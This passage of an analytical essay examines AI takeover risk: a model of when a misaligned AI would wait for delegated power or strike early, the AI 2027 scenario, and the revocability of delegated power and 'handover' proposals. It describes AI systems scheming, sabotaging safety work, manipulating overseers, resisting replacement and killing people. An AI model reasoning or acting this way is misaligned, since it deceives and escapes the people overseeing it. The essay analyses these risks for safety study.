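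Suppose p(now) is 5 per cent and p(later) is 60 per cent. If r is 50 per cent, waiting gives the AI a 30 per cent chance overall, so it should wait. If r is 5 per cent, waiting gives it a 3 per cent chance, so it should act now. The two options are equal when r is about 8 per cent. An AI with a 50 per cent chance of surviving each year would therefore wait three years for the better odds (r is 12.5 per cent) but not four (r is 6.25 per cent).

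Delegation can make a later takeover more likely to succeed, because it gives the AI more authority and because people who depend on a system are slower to replace it. An AI that ultimately means to use force therefore has a good reason to collect permissions first. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses "turn" for the moment when such a system judges that it has enough power to pursue its real aims despite resistance.

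The inequality leaves out how much the AI values never trying. On the scale above, where success is worth 100 and failure 0, a 5 per cent chance of success is worth 5. An AI that values its ordinary work at 20 wouldn't take that gamble however small r was. So a short future gives an AI reason to try early only if it places little value on never trying.

An AI waiting to be given power also keeps doing its ordinary work, and gets whatever it values in that work. In a report on scheming, Carlsmith notes that training would probably shape an AI's other motives to fit good performance, so it might give up very little by behaving well.

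Some researchers want to give AI systems a more attractive alternative to takeover. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes paying misaligned AI systems to reveal themselves and cooperate while they are still too weak to take over. A reader who commented on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* expected such systems to value any peaceful alternative at "very close to zero", because they would share almost none of our values and people would fail to make their promises binding. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that an AI bent on preserving itself would probably keep a deal only until it could take over. A deal might still be worth making with a weak system, which could at least tell people what had gone wrong in its training.

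The inequality also leaves out how impatient the AI is and how much it would gain by succeeding. An AI that cares only about the next six months has no reason to wait a year for a chance to escape. An AI that values every additional paperclip equally might accept a tiny chance of success if success meant 10⁷⁰ paperclips.

### What shortens the wait

Developers replace their models quickly. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 nine weeks after it announced Claude Mythos Preview. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that a self-preserving AI might act urgently if it knew a new version would replace it, even without being sure that its plan would work.

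A model's goals can outlast the model. Carlsmith imagines three successive models, of which only the last will be able to escape. The first gains from waiting only if the last has similar goals. It might help to train its successor and pass its goals on, but it would need the skill and the opportunity to do so under monitoring, and the second model would then have to do the same. If each handover succeeded 70 per cent of the time, the chance that the last model had similar goals (r) would be 49 per cent. Similar training might also give all three models similar goals without any plotting, in which case replacing one would hardly lower r.

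Retraining can also change a model's goals. An AI that pretends to have the right goals may give its trainers nothing to correct, so its real goals might survive. Carlsmith thinks it is far from obvious that this would work, since training could change those goals as a side effect.

An AI faces rival systems that may gain power first, or leave it with a smaller share if it wins. A model at a second-rate company might foresee an uprising in which many systems with different aims compete for power, and expect to gain nothing from it.

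People might also act before an AI becomes too powerful to stop. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, applies an idea from the study of war: a side whose power is growing can't credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger, so the declining side may prefer to fight while it can. An AI that expects this has a reason to move first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise warns that both sides might have an incentive to strike first even if both would rather cooperate.

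A sudden jump in capability also shortens the wait if the AI itself improves enormously within weeks, because its chance of success rises before anybody has had time to replace it. But if the jump comes in a new model with different goals, the old model loses its chance because the new one replaces it.

In the example, people are better off if the AI is impatient, because a patient AI has a 30 per cent chance of ending up in power and an impatient one has 5 per cent. The impatient AI is also likely to fail visibly, which would warn people about the next one. This advantage disappears if even a failed attempt would be catastrophic, or if p(now) is already high.

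### A system with no need to wait

A sufficiently capable AI might have nothing to gain by waiting. If it already has a 99 per cent chance of success, waiting can be better only if r is also above 99 per cent. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligence would be in this position if capabilities rose very fast. He doesn't think it is obvious, though, because such a system would arrive in a world full of slightly weaker ones. Some would be guarding it, and others would belong to rival companies that were also advancing quickly.

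Bales questions whether even a strong AI would choose force. If it attacked people, they would retaliate with the AI systems they still controlled, and they might find allies among the AI systems they didn't. Nations often gain more from trading with each other than from fighting, and an AI that wanted human labour could pay for it. The argument that an AI would rule by force is strongest in what Bales calls a Goldilocks zone, where the AI can overpower people but still needs their work or fears their interference. A stronger system might have no use for power over people, but it would still be dangerous if it wanted unlimited resources, because it could take the land and energy that people live on without ruling them.

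Mohseni's model shows when trade would stop protecting people. Suppose that an AI cares nothing about them, and that it could produce a fraction θ of its full output without their help. People need one share of the world's resources to keep the labour and infrastructure the AI uses going, and another to be as well off as they were before AI. Let x be the larger of the two. Both sides can gain from cooperating only if

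θ < 1 − x.

If x is 25 per cent, for example, an AI that cooperates keeps at most 75 per cent of its maximum output. Once it could produce more than that alone, it would do better to work alone and keep everything.

This condition concerns the AI's independence from people, not its capability. Even a brilliant system would have a selfish reason to keep people well while it needed them to run its power stations, but it would lose that reason once it had its own robots and mines. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, whom Mohseni quotes, recognise that the most capable systems "may simply not need anything from humans". But an AI might be able to defeat people long before it could manage without them. It would then have to wait for somebody to build the robots, and the easiest way to get them built might be to let people pay for them.

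### Authority first and force later in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (2025), by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three colleagues, tells a story of this kind about an imaginary American company, OpenBrain. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Of the two endings, only the "race" ending, which they wrote first because it seemed the most plausible, ends in takeover.

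In September 2027 OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of Agent-4, an AI that researches AI better than any person. Its goals differ from the company's, but it doesn't try to escape, because the company will give it more responsibility and the job of designing its successor as long as it looks trustworthy. It already runs the company's cybersecurity. Researchers find signs that it is sabotaging their safety work, and one of them leaks a memo to the press. With a Chinese rival two months behind, a committee of executives and officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

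Agent-4 then builds Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 makes sure that the committee sees reasons to trust it, and by December it is advising senior politicians and generals. It could plausibly stage a coup by then, but people might still manage to switch it off, so it prefers to gain power within the existing political system.

In 2028 OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public. The AI persuades the American armed forces that China is building terrifying weapons, and Chinese AI systems make the same argument about the United States in Beijing. Both countries set up special zones where AI directs the construction of factories, which are producing a million robots a month by the end of the year. In 2029 the two countries agree to replace their systems with a shared one, Consensus-1, which is supposed to serve everybody but is really a bargain between the AI systems. It waits "unusually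 long" before turning on people, because each month makes its success more certain, and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030.

By then the takeover is long over. In the scenario, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people had a plausible chance of controlling their own future. For the next two and a half years, politicians still hold office and approve most of what the AI does, but they can't overrule it. In the inequality, r is close to 1 because nobody can remove the AI, so waiting is worthwhile for even a small improvement in its odds.

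*AI 2027*'s own summary says that persuading people to deploy the AI widely isn't very difficult, because it is "what the humans wanted to do anyways". A story can't establish that delegation is easier than seizure, since its writers decided how everyone in it would behave. It does show that delegation and seizure fit together without any character acting absurdly.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues have revised their dates several times. In November 2025 they added a note saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AI that matches people at nearly everything, and that their median estimates had been somewhat later. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reports that they then moved autonomous coding to the early 2030s and superintelligence to 2034. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made Kokotajlo's median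 date for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers, earlier, moving it from late 2029 to mid-2028.

According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the world was moving at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace by mid-2026. The scenario had wrongly predicted that China would merge its AI projects by then. The update also describes very fast jumps in capability as less likely than previously thought, because developers need time to retrain models after each improvement in their methods. A follow-up scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), gives OpenBrain two American rivals only a month behind, because the real race had no single dominant company.

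These revisions make waiting riskier for the AI than it was in the original story. A slower rise in capability gives people more time to catch or replace a system like Agent-4, and close rivals might gain power first. But no evidence so far bears directly on the story's order of events, in which the AI gains authority first and uses force later.

### Which meanings survive

The strongest claim is that delegating power to an AI meets less resistance than a seizure would. Bales distinguishes power over other people from power to do things, and most delegated power begins as the second kind. Giving an assistant access to a mailbox lets both the assistant and the person who gave it access do more, so neither has a reason to object. A seizure gives people an obvious reason to fight. But delegation can also meet resistance. In *AI 2027*, the leak causes a public outcry and foreign leaders demand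 a pause, and the committee would have voted 6–4 against Agent-4 if two members had changed sides. People may also start to resist only when they try to take the power back.

Being given power takes less capability than seizing it when the amount of power is small, but this is doubtful for decisive power. Michigan gave authority to a program that was nearly always wrong, but people found out and corrected it. To hold power over a whole society, an AI would have to be good enough at most important work for people to go on preferring it for years. *AI 2027* argues that its story would work even if Agent-5 had only the political skills of a typical corporate lobbyist, but the story also needs Agent-5 to outdo every scientist and weapons designer. Delegation still has the advantage that developers are already trying to build systems this useful, while nobody is paying them to build one that can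 defeat an army of its own accord.

The claim about intention is correct almost by definition, since a system can't seize power without trying. This makes delegation a more likely route to takeover, because fewer things have to be true of the AI. But it has little to do with ease, since a task can be easy or hard only for a system that is trying to do it.

An AI that wants power can also use delegation to prepare to seize it. But preparing takes time, and a model that its developer will replace in nine weeks can't count on having enough time unless its successors want the same things.

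## Whether delegated power can be taken back

A developer that replaces one AI model with another takes power away from the old model but not from AI, just as a shop that replaces its bookkeeper still depends on a bookkeeper. People have taken delegated power back only if they can do without the arrangement or change its terms. They usually can when they delegate to employees, officials and machines. For example, voters can remove a government, and a pilot can switch off the autopilot and fly by hand.

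### What makes delegation revocable

Suppose a shop owner suspects her bookkeeper of stealing. She can dismiss him because she knows enough about bookkeeping to manage for a few weeks, and because other bookkeepers are looking for work. There is a limit to how fast he can steal, so a monthly check should catch him before the shop fails. She can read the books herself or pay an auditor to do it. She is also the one losing the money, and the police will help her if he refuses to leave.

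Her position meets five conditions: she still has the skill, a substitute is available, she has time to react, she knows what the bookkeeper is doing, and someone has both the motive and the power to take the work back. One condition can sometimes make up for another. Few people could rewire their own house, for example, but they can call a different electrician. AI is unusual because it could weaken all five at once. The same system might do the work, do it faster than anyone can follow, write the only report on it, and put the people who could replace it out of work.

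A society can lose a skill even if no individual does. Suppose careers last 40 years, workers' ages are evenly spread, and employers stop training newcomers once an AI can do the job. Three-quarters of the skilled people are still working after ten years, half after twenty, and none after forty. Revoking the delegation in year five would be inconvenient, but in year 35 it would mean training a new workforce with hardly any teachers.

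Finding a substitute also takes time. An organisation can safely take power back from its AI only if it can survive without the AI for at least as long as it needs to get a replacement working. The furniture importer might last eight weeks and need three to find someone who can sort out the suppliers. A power grid might last a few hours and need years, if the engineers who could run it by hand have retired. Switching to a rival company's AI could be much faster, but it would only transfer the power to another AI.

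People with reason to take back delegated power often lack the authority to do it. When Michigan's MiDAS program wrongly accused people of benefits fraud, only the agency could stop it. Lawyers and courts gave the accused a way to put pressure on the agency. Kulveit and colleagues worry that such ways of influencing governments would weaken once governments no longer needed their citizens' work.

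### When dependence becomes permanent

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses failure-mode analysis, which traces how something could go wrong and which barriers might stop it. One outcome it examines is permanent human disempowerment, in which humanity loses meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction and every realistic way of regaining it. People might still be numerous and rich. Dependence on AI, temporary delegation and limited interruptions of control don't meet this definition.

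For the gradual route, they set out a chain of conditions:

1. People transfer important authority to AI systems.
2. People's meaningful agency erodes. This is their practical ability to shape important goals, challenge decisions and change the arrangements.
3. The realistic means of restoring that agency disappear.
4. The loss is therefore permanent.

Each step needs its own evidence, because people can delegate a great deal and still keep the right to decide, a replacement for the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Some programmers let an agent run commands without approval, which is evidence for the first step. MiDAS is a small example of the second, since claimants struggled for years to challenge its decisions. Nobody has shown the third step happening to a whole society.

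Sienicki and Sienicki also distinguish how much influence people have now from how likely they are to avoid losing it for good. A patient under anaesthetic has no influence over the surgeon but will almost certainly regain it within hours. A country could be in the opposite position if its people still made nearly every decision but it was closing the schools that train their successors.

Permanent disempowerment can also happen without a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 per cent, and that people would have an 80 per cent chance of avoiding permanent loss of power if one happened. Catastrophes then contribute 2 percentage points of risk. If the chance of permanent loss without a catastrophe is 3 per cent, the total risk is 5 per cent, and a government that prepares only for catastrophes ignores more than half of it.

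Waiting can't prove that a loss of control is permanent, because people who haven't recovered control after fifty years might still recover it later. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore require an explanation of why every realistic way of recovering it would remain unavailable. This requirement is useful because writers on AI risk often move from "hard to reverse" to "irreversible" without an argument. But nobody could meet it until it was too late to act, and a loss of control that lasted two centuries would be terrible even if it eventually ended.

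In their analysis, switching off an AI works if people notice the danger in time, can reach the parts responsible, and can stop them without causing something worse. An organisation may have the legal authority and physical access to switch an AI off but no acceptable way to operate without it. A backup helps only if it is independent of whatever went wrong. Extra copies of the same AI would keep a service going, but people would have to switch those off too.

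### Doctors who worked with AI

The best-known evidence on retained skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to look for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 four Polish clinics began using an AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen. They used it on some days and not on others, so researchers could see how well the doctors did without it after getting used to it.

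*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies from roughly the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before the AI arrived, and in 22.4 per cent of the 648 they did without it afterwards. The statistical uncertainty is wide, with a plausible fall of anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors were experienced, each having done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

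With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations. This was higher than the 22.4 per cent they found with it off, but no better than their rate before the AI arrived. Earlier trials that compared assisted with unassisted doctors may have exaggerated the benefit if working with the AI had already made the unassisted doctors worse.

However, the doctors also became busier during the same period. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists and did almost twice as many examinations. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but busier doctors might have found fewer adenomas even if they had never used AI. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. Sánchez's review of AI in medical diagnosis, *Augmentation or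 erosion?* (2026), classes the result as a "signal", its label for findings that rest on one study or on a design open to other explanations.

A Norwegian trial came closer to testing revocation, because the researchers took the AI away. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used a similar tool. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp (a growth of any type) at least 5 millimetres across.

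| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. The inexperienced doctors' final figure looks better than their first, but the difference nearly disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctor did each examination. They seem to have benefited from the tool while it was on but learned little from it.

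Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. When researchers measured the Polish doctors' unassisted work, the doctors were still using AI on other days, and they may have become less attentive on the days without it. That would make delegation easier to reverse, since attention should return faster than knowledge. The two studies aren't directly comparable, though, because the Norwegian trial ignored smaller polyps, and some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in its last phase.

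Every doctor in both studies had learned to do colonoscopies before the study began, and the Norwegian beginners had each done at least 100. Neither study can show how well doctors who trained with AI from the first day would cope without it. Those doctors will be the most important case once a generation of older doctors has retired.

### The five-second pause

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered in about 36 minutes. Bloomberg estimated that the market lost $862 billion in 20 minutes (ForexLive, 2010). A fund manager's program had been selling a huge number of E-Minis, contracts whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. As prices fell, the number of buyers shrank.

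FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in E-Minis for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m. Selling eased, buyers returned and the price began to recover. The pause broke the spiral, but the fund manager's program, which had helped to start it, went on selling until 2:51.

*Gradual AI Disempowerment* (Eisenpress, 2024) uses the market crash of 6 May 2010 as a warning that algorithms can move too fast for human oversight. They did move too fast for anyone trying to follow events that afternoon, but people had foreseen the problem and installed a safeguard, which worked before anybody understood what was happening. The regulators' full findings are dated 30 September, almost five months later (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, 2010). People can therefore halt a system even when there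 is very little time to react, if they decide beforehand what will trigger the halt.

Regulators then added more of these safeguards, according to the *Investor Bulletin* from the SEC, which regulates American stock markets. From June 2010, exchanges paused trading in a single share for five minutes if its price moved too sharply. From 2013, a new system aimed to prevent trades outside a set price band. Regulators also lowered the triggers for halting the entire market, from falls of 10, 20 and 30 per cent in a day to 7, 13 and 20 per cent. The market had not reached the old triggers in 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell by about 9 per cent at its worst. The new 7 per cent trigger halted trading four times in March 2020.

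This is a good precedent for institutions that learn from a failure and keep control of fast machines, but it is an easy case. A simple program can monitor a share price, and investors can wait five minutes to sell. A hospital can't stop in the middle of an operation. And no one has a measure of how much influence people have lost over their government, so it is hard to see what would trigger a halt to gradual disempowerment.

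### Schools that changed their minds

Los Angeles banned ChatGPT from its schools in December 2022, and New York City blocked it on school devices and networks the following month. The bans didn't last. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that New York's schools chancellor was ready to "embrace" the chatbot by May 2023, and that Los Angeles was considering a more permissive policy by August.

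In September 2026 both districts reversed course again. New York barred students up to the eighth grade, when they are about 14, from using generative AI, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all its students. Klein (2026), in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*, reports that New York's ban covers nearly 600,000 students, two-thirds of the city's total, and connects the restrictions to growing worries about overreliance on technology.

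The districts could do this because the five conditions still held. Teachers knew how to run a class without a chatbot, and the old books and exercises still worked. Parents and teachers could see what was happening to children's homework and could complain to a mayor or school board. The school year also gave everyone a natural time to make the change. Conditions were similar when OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT's browser in 2023 and when Anthropic cut off internet access for its internal evaluations, since each company could carry on without what it had removed.

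The limits may last no longer than the earlier bans. News 12's *New York City schools ban student use of generative AI* (2026) reports that New York's moratorium lasts one year, and a school can't easily control what students do at home. Still, the districts acted almost four years after ChatGPT's release, when many people already relied on it. If the moratorium leads more children to learn to write unaided, it will also preserve a skill that people would need in order to take back other kinds of work.

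### The argument from slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society about as gradually as electricity or the internet did. In their view, AI methods may improve quickly, but products that use them spread more slowly because people have to learn new habits, companies have to reorganise, and regulators have to be satisfied, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work.

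On this view, people will have time to notice problems and fix them. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea that control means a person approving every action. They point to audits, monitoring, fail-safes and limits on what a system can access. They expect more and more human work to be directing and supervising AI. Companies that lose control of their systems should suffer for it in the market and in court. The flash crash fits this view rather well.

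Programming doesn't fit the pattern of slow adoption, since Claude took over most of the coding at Anthropic in little more than a year. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that an AI company is unusually eager to use AI and that its programmers can test code before using it. But Anthropic's staff and users of Claude Code have also started to hand supervision to AI. If AI takes over supervision as well, people may not stay in charge of it, even if other fields adopt it slowly.

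A stronger objection is that adopting a technology slowly doesn't ensure that people can give it up later. Electricity spread slowly, and no modern city could now do without it. In the example of the 40-year careers, a gradual change preserves less skill than a sudden one, because more of the people who remember the old way have retired by the time anyone wants to return to it.

Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that people depend on electricity without being ruled by it. Electricity makes no decisions, so people can rely on it completely and still choose what to do with it. AI could be similar if people hand over tasks but keep the decisions. Their case therefore depends less on how fast AI is adopted than on whether people keep supervising it themselves. Slow adoption only gives people more time to make that choice.

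Sienicki and Sienicki also argue that institutions can improve every year and still fall behind if AI systems gain ability and authority faster. Aviation, medicine and nuclear power all became safer as people developed standards and procedures. This is good reason to expect institutions to adapt to AI, but it doesn't show that they will adapt quickly enough.

### Why AI might not replace bureaucracy

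In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi compare large AI models to markets and bureaucracies. They call all of these social technologies, meaning systematic ways of reorganising relationships between people. A language model connects its user to the thousands of people whose writing it learned from, even though the user seems to be dealing only with a machine. Farrell and Shalizi think the fear of machines running society wrongly assumes that these models are becoming self-motivated agents.

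Farrell and Shalizi deny that even artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly human ability in every area, would lead to a "truly post-human bureaucracy". They draw heavily on Herbert Simon, who studied both AI and administration. Simon argued that nobody in an organisation has the time or attention to consider everything, so organisations divide decisions among people who each see a part. Any AI that joins such an organisation will have to work with its imperfect rules and conflicting aims. Farrell and Shalizi expect the results to be messy and varied, and think people can study them as they happen but not predict them.

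This helps to explain why a more capable AI might not simply take over a ministry. Suppose a transport department has to choose between a cheaper road and a quieter one. A better noise forecast won't settle the choice, because residents and taxpayers want different things. Somebody has to make a decision that both sides will accept, and they may not accept one made by a machine. If it turns out badly, they will also want an official they can blame or a minister they can vote out.

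The strongest reply is that people can lose control of a bureaucracy without it becoming post-human. Michigan's benefits agency kept its officials, procedures and legal responsibility while MiDAS decided thousands of cases alone. A minister who can't check an AI's forecast, or find anyone else to make one, may sign whatever the AI recommends and still take the blame. In the mixed case, where an AI does want power, the usual officials and procedures would also help it take power unnoticed.

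Farrell and Shalizi describe language models as statistical models of language that people have rigged up to produce something loosely like reasoning. Even if that is how the models work, agents built on them already carry out long tasks and use other people's accounts. People can come to depend on such systems whether or not "agent" is the best word for them. Farrell and Shalizi's comparison with markets can also support the view that delegated power is hard to take back, since people invented markets and no government finds it easy to overrule one.

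### Protection by law and property

Matthew Barnett, who compared humanity's possible decline to that of the aristocracy, thinks people could be safe without being in charge. They would be like a retired person living comfortably on savings, investments or a pension. In an economy run mostly by AI, people could still own land and companies and trade what they owned for whatever they needed.

Barnett adds that any one person is already far weaker than everyone else combined, and would have no chance if the rest of the world decided to rob them. Most people don't live in fear of this, because courts and police protect them. He thinks laws could protect humans in the same way even if AI systems together became much more powerful than all humans combined.

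Barnett's argument partly supports the view that delegated power can be taken back, because ownership includes the right to dismiss a manager. If courts still enforced that right, shareholders could replace an AI that ran their company badly. But Barnett mainly claims that people might not need to take power back. His scenario could count as an AI takeover under the definition used here, though people would be well off.

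Barnett has a fair answer to the objection that chimpanzees couldn't have protected their forests by passing a law against humans. Chimpanzees never had laws, contracts or anything that humans needed their agreement to use, whereas people would start with nearly all the world's property and a legal system that AI systems had learned to work within. The AI systems might also want to keep the law strong to protect themselves from each other, and robbing humans could make every other owner worry about their own property.

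A more serious reply is that legal protection depends on who enforces the law. Pensions are safe largely because retired people vote, because the police and judges have parents, and because most workers expect to retire one day. AI systems would never be in the position of the humans they protected. If they also did the work of the courts and the police, the law would protect people only for as long as the AI systems, or whoever controlled them, had some reason to uphold it.

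History gives some support to both sides. The United States signed hundreds of treaties with Native American nations and broke many of them once settlers wanted the land and the nations were too weak to resist. Yet in 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that a large area of Oklahoma was still a Creek reservation for purposes of criminal law, because Congress had never ended it. The old promises still had legal force, but the Creek had to wait more than a century and needed a court independent enough to rule against Oklahoma.

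## Whether people should hand over control deliberately

If people might never get power back from AI systems, a deliberate handover would have to be right the first time. Some people who write about AI, and some who build it, think it could be. By late 2026 their view was known as "handoverism", and the heads of rival AI companies were publicly disowning it.

### Three claims under one name

People use the word "handover" for three different claims: that a handover will happen, that it would be good, and that somebody is planning one. A person can believe any of these without the others. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a conversation with a man who builds AI at one of the big labs. He expected humanity to be ruled permanently by an AI, with luck a benevolent one. He didn't prefer this, but he saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and he feared extinction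 more. So he predicted a handover without really recommending it.

People often use evidence for one claim to support a different one. A forecast that competition will remove people from decisions doesn't show that this would be desirable, and an essay praising benevolent machines doesn't prove that a company intends to put one in charge.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, mainly addresses the prediction that AI will sideline humans. He adapted *The Silent Consensus* (2026) from a lecture he gave at Harvard in October, and wrote that the views were his own and not necessarily OpenAI's. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said people in the industry share this expectation because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they agree it is good.

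Nobody has measured how common any of the three claims is. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Teslo estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the labs holds some version of handoverism, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside the labs. This is an informal guess by a writer who had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier, and "some version" includes both people who welcome a handover and people who are resigned to it. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, repeats the estimate as a measure of support, although some of the people it counts, like the man from the lab, would not say they support a handover.

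### The case for a trustworthy AI in charge

"Against Against Handover", published by the essayist Scott Alexander in October 2026, makes the best-known case that handing over control could be good. As Parekh summarises it, Alexander separates handoverism from successionism, the view that AI should succeed humans as rulers of the Earth even at humans' expense. Almost everyone in AI safety rejects successionism. Handoverists put human interests first, but think aligned AI systems in positions of control may serve those interests best.

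Handing control to AI deliberately is easiest to accept for people who see the state as a provider of services. On that view, people want fair courts, safe streets and clean water, and put up with politicians to get them. If an AI that shared their interests could provide these better, they would have the same reason to let it govern as to let a surgeon operate.

*AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that supporters make a similar argument from self-driving cars. Once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers, they argue, people should drive much less, and refusing to hand over the wheel starts to look irrational or even unethical. The argument works well for cars because everybody agrees on what counts as a bad trip and the passenger still chooses the destination. But much of a government's work is choosing goals, and people disagree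 about those however well the government pursues them.

Still, the argument doesn't require a perfect AI, only one that is a better bet than people. Let G be the value of living under a good AI, B the value of living under a bad one, K the value of keeping control, and q the chance that the AI is good. Handing over is the better bet if q is greater than

(K − B)/(G − B).

An AI would use the same arithmetic to decide whether to attempt a takeover. If G is 100, K is 70 and B is 0, people should want to be at least 70 per cent sure that the AI is good before handing over control. If a bad AI would be far worse than extinction, with B at −900, they should want to be 97 per cent sure. But someone who expects human control to end in disaster anyway might put K at 10. If B is again 0, that person should accept an AI with an 11 per cent chance of being good. Much of the disagreement about handover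 is therefore about K, and the man from the lab reached his conclusion largely because he thought the alternatives were so bad.

The formula leaves out the option of waiting. People who keep control this year can hand it over next year, when they know more, but they may not be able to reverse a handover. That is a good reason to wait even when q is above the threshold, unless waiting is dangerous.

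### From a guardian to a god

Alexander describes five forms of handover, which Parekh lists as Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. Turkey's army saw itself as the guardian of the secular republic that Kemal Atatürk founded, and it overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980. A Kemalist AI would presumably leave ordinary politics to people and step in only to protect the basic order. "President Claude" suggests an AI in an executive office, and "Parliament of Angels" suggests a group of AIs that decide together. In political philosophy, a night-watchman state protects people from violence, theft and fraud and otherwise leaves them alone.

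In the form called God, people would ask a godlike AI to "please arrange the world as you see fit" once they were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo thinks Alexander favours this form, though she isn't certain she has understood him correctly.

The limited forms would change daily life much less, but they could transfer just as much power. If a guardian decides for itself when the basic order is in danger and nobody can stop it from acting, people govern only as long as it lets them. Turkish voters chose their governments between coups, but the army decided which results could stand. A night watchman strong enough to stop every army could also do much more than keep watch. Whether these forms count as an AI takeover depends far more on whether people could overrule the AI than on how often it interferes.

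According to Teslo, the most concrete account of handover is *AI 2040*, a proposal by some of the most prominent members of the AI safety community. She had trouble finding out what handover would look like in practice, which is a serious gap in most of the debate. Someone would have to choose the AI, decide which powers it got first, and set how long people could still reverse the decision, and supporters of handover could disagree about all three.

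### Who would have to agree

Teslo objects that people would be looked after in comfort but would no longer decide the direction of their civilisation. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would have consented to the arrangement.

A referendum would answer part of this objection, but a permanent handover would also bind everyone born afterwards, and no later majority could repeal it as it could an ordinary law. An AI that cared about people might refuse to rule anyone who hadn't agreed, or hand power back when asked. Under "as you see fit", though, the AI would decide how much people's agreement counted.

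In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) records his refusal in case a future machine reads it: "I do not consent." He argues that perfect alignment is impossible because every person, group and AI is a coalition of competing wills and so isn't aligned with itself. No settlement can satisfy all of those wills, so a permanent peace would leave some of them losing forever, and they would be right to reject it. He concludes that nobody can trust any single force with authority over everyone.

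The first part of Zhou's argument proves less than he wants. Human governments are badly aligned with their citizens too, so Alexander could answer that an imperfect AI might still be an improvement. The point about permanent losers is much harder to answer. People who lose an election accept the result partly because they may win the next one, and a handover would take away that chance even if the AI ruled well.

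Being looked after may also change people. In 1861 the philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote that people were badly mistaken to say, as they often did, that despotism would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed. He thought people who never had to decide anything together would lose the ability and the wish to do so. A supporter of handover can reply that most people take little part in government now and find plenty to do elsewhere. That is true, but they can take part when something matters enough to them.

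In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. She wants it to set the pace of AI development, but a similar body could also consider whether to hand control to AI systems. One difficulty with every proposal of this kind is that the body would need some way to make companies and governments obey it.

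Connor Williams writes that handover is extremely unpopular with the general public. He is probably right, but the polls in the news that month covered related subjects rather than handover itself. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, cites one in which 57 per cent of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community, and another that found broad support for more oversight of AI. People can oppose a data centre because of its noise without having any view on who should govern in 2050. But politicians have begun to take a position. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has called for humans to keep control of AI, and Mills quotes Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, as saying that God gave dominion over the Earth to people and not to robots or agents.

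### How anyone could know

Alexander's condition for the most complete handover is that people determine "to our own satisfaction" that the AI is fully aligned. Teslo asks how people could ever determine this. They can be satisfied and still be wrong, and an AI that wanted power would do its best to convince them it was aligned.

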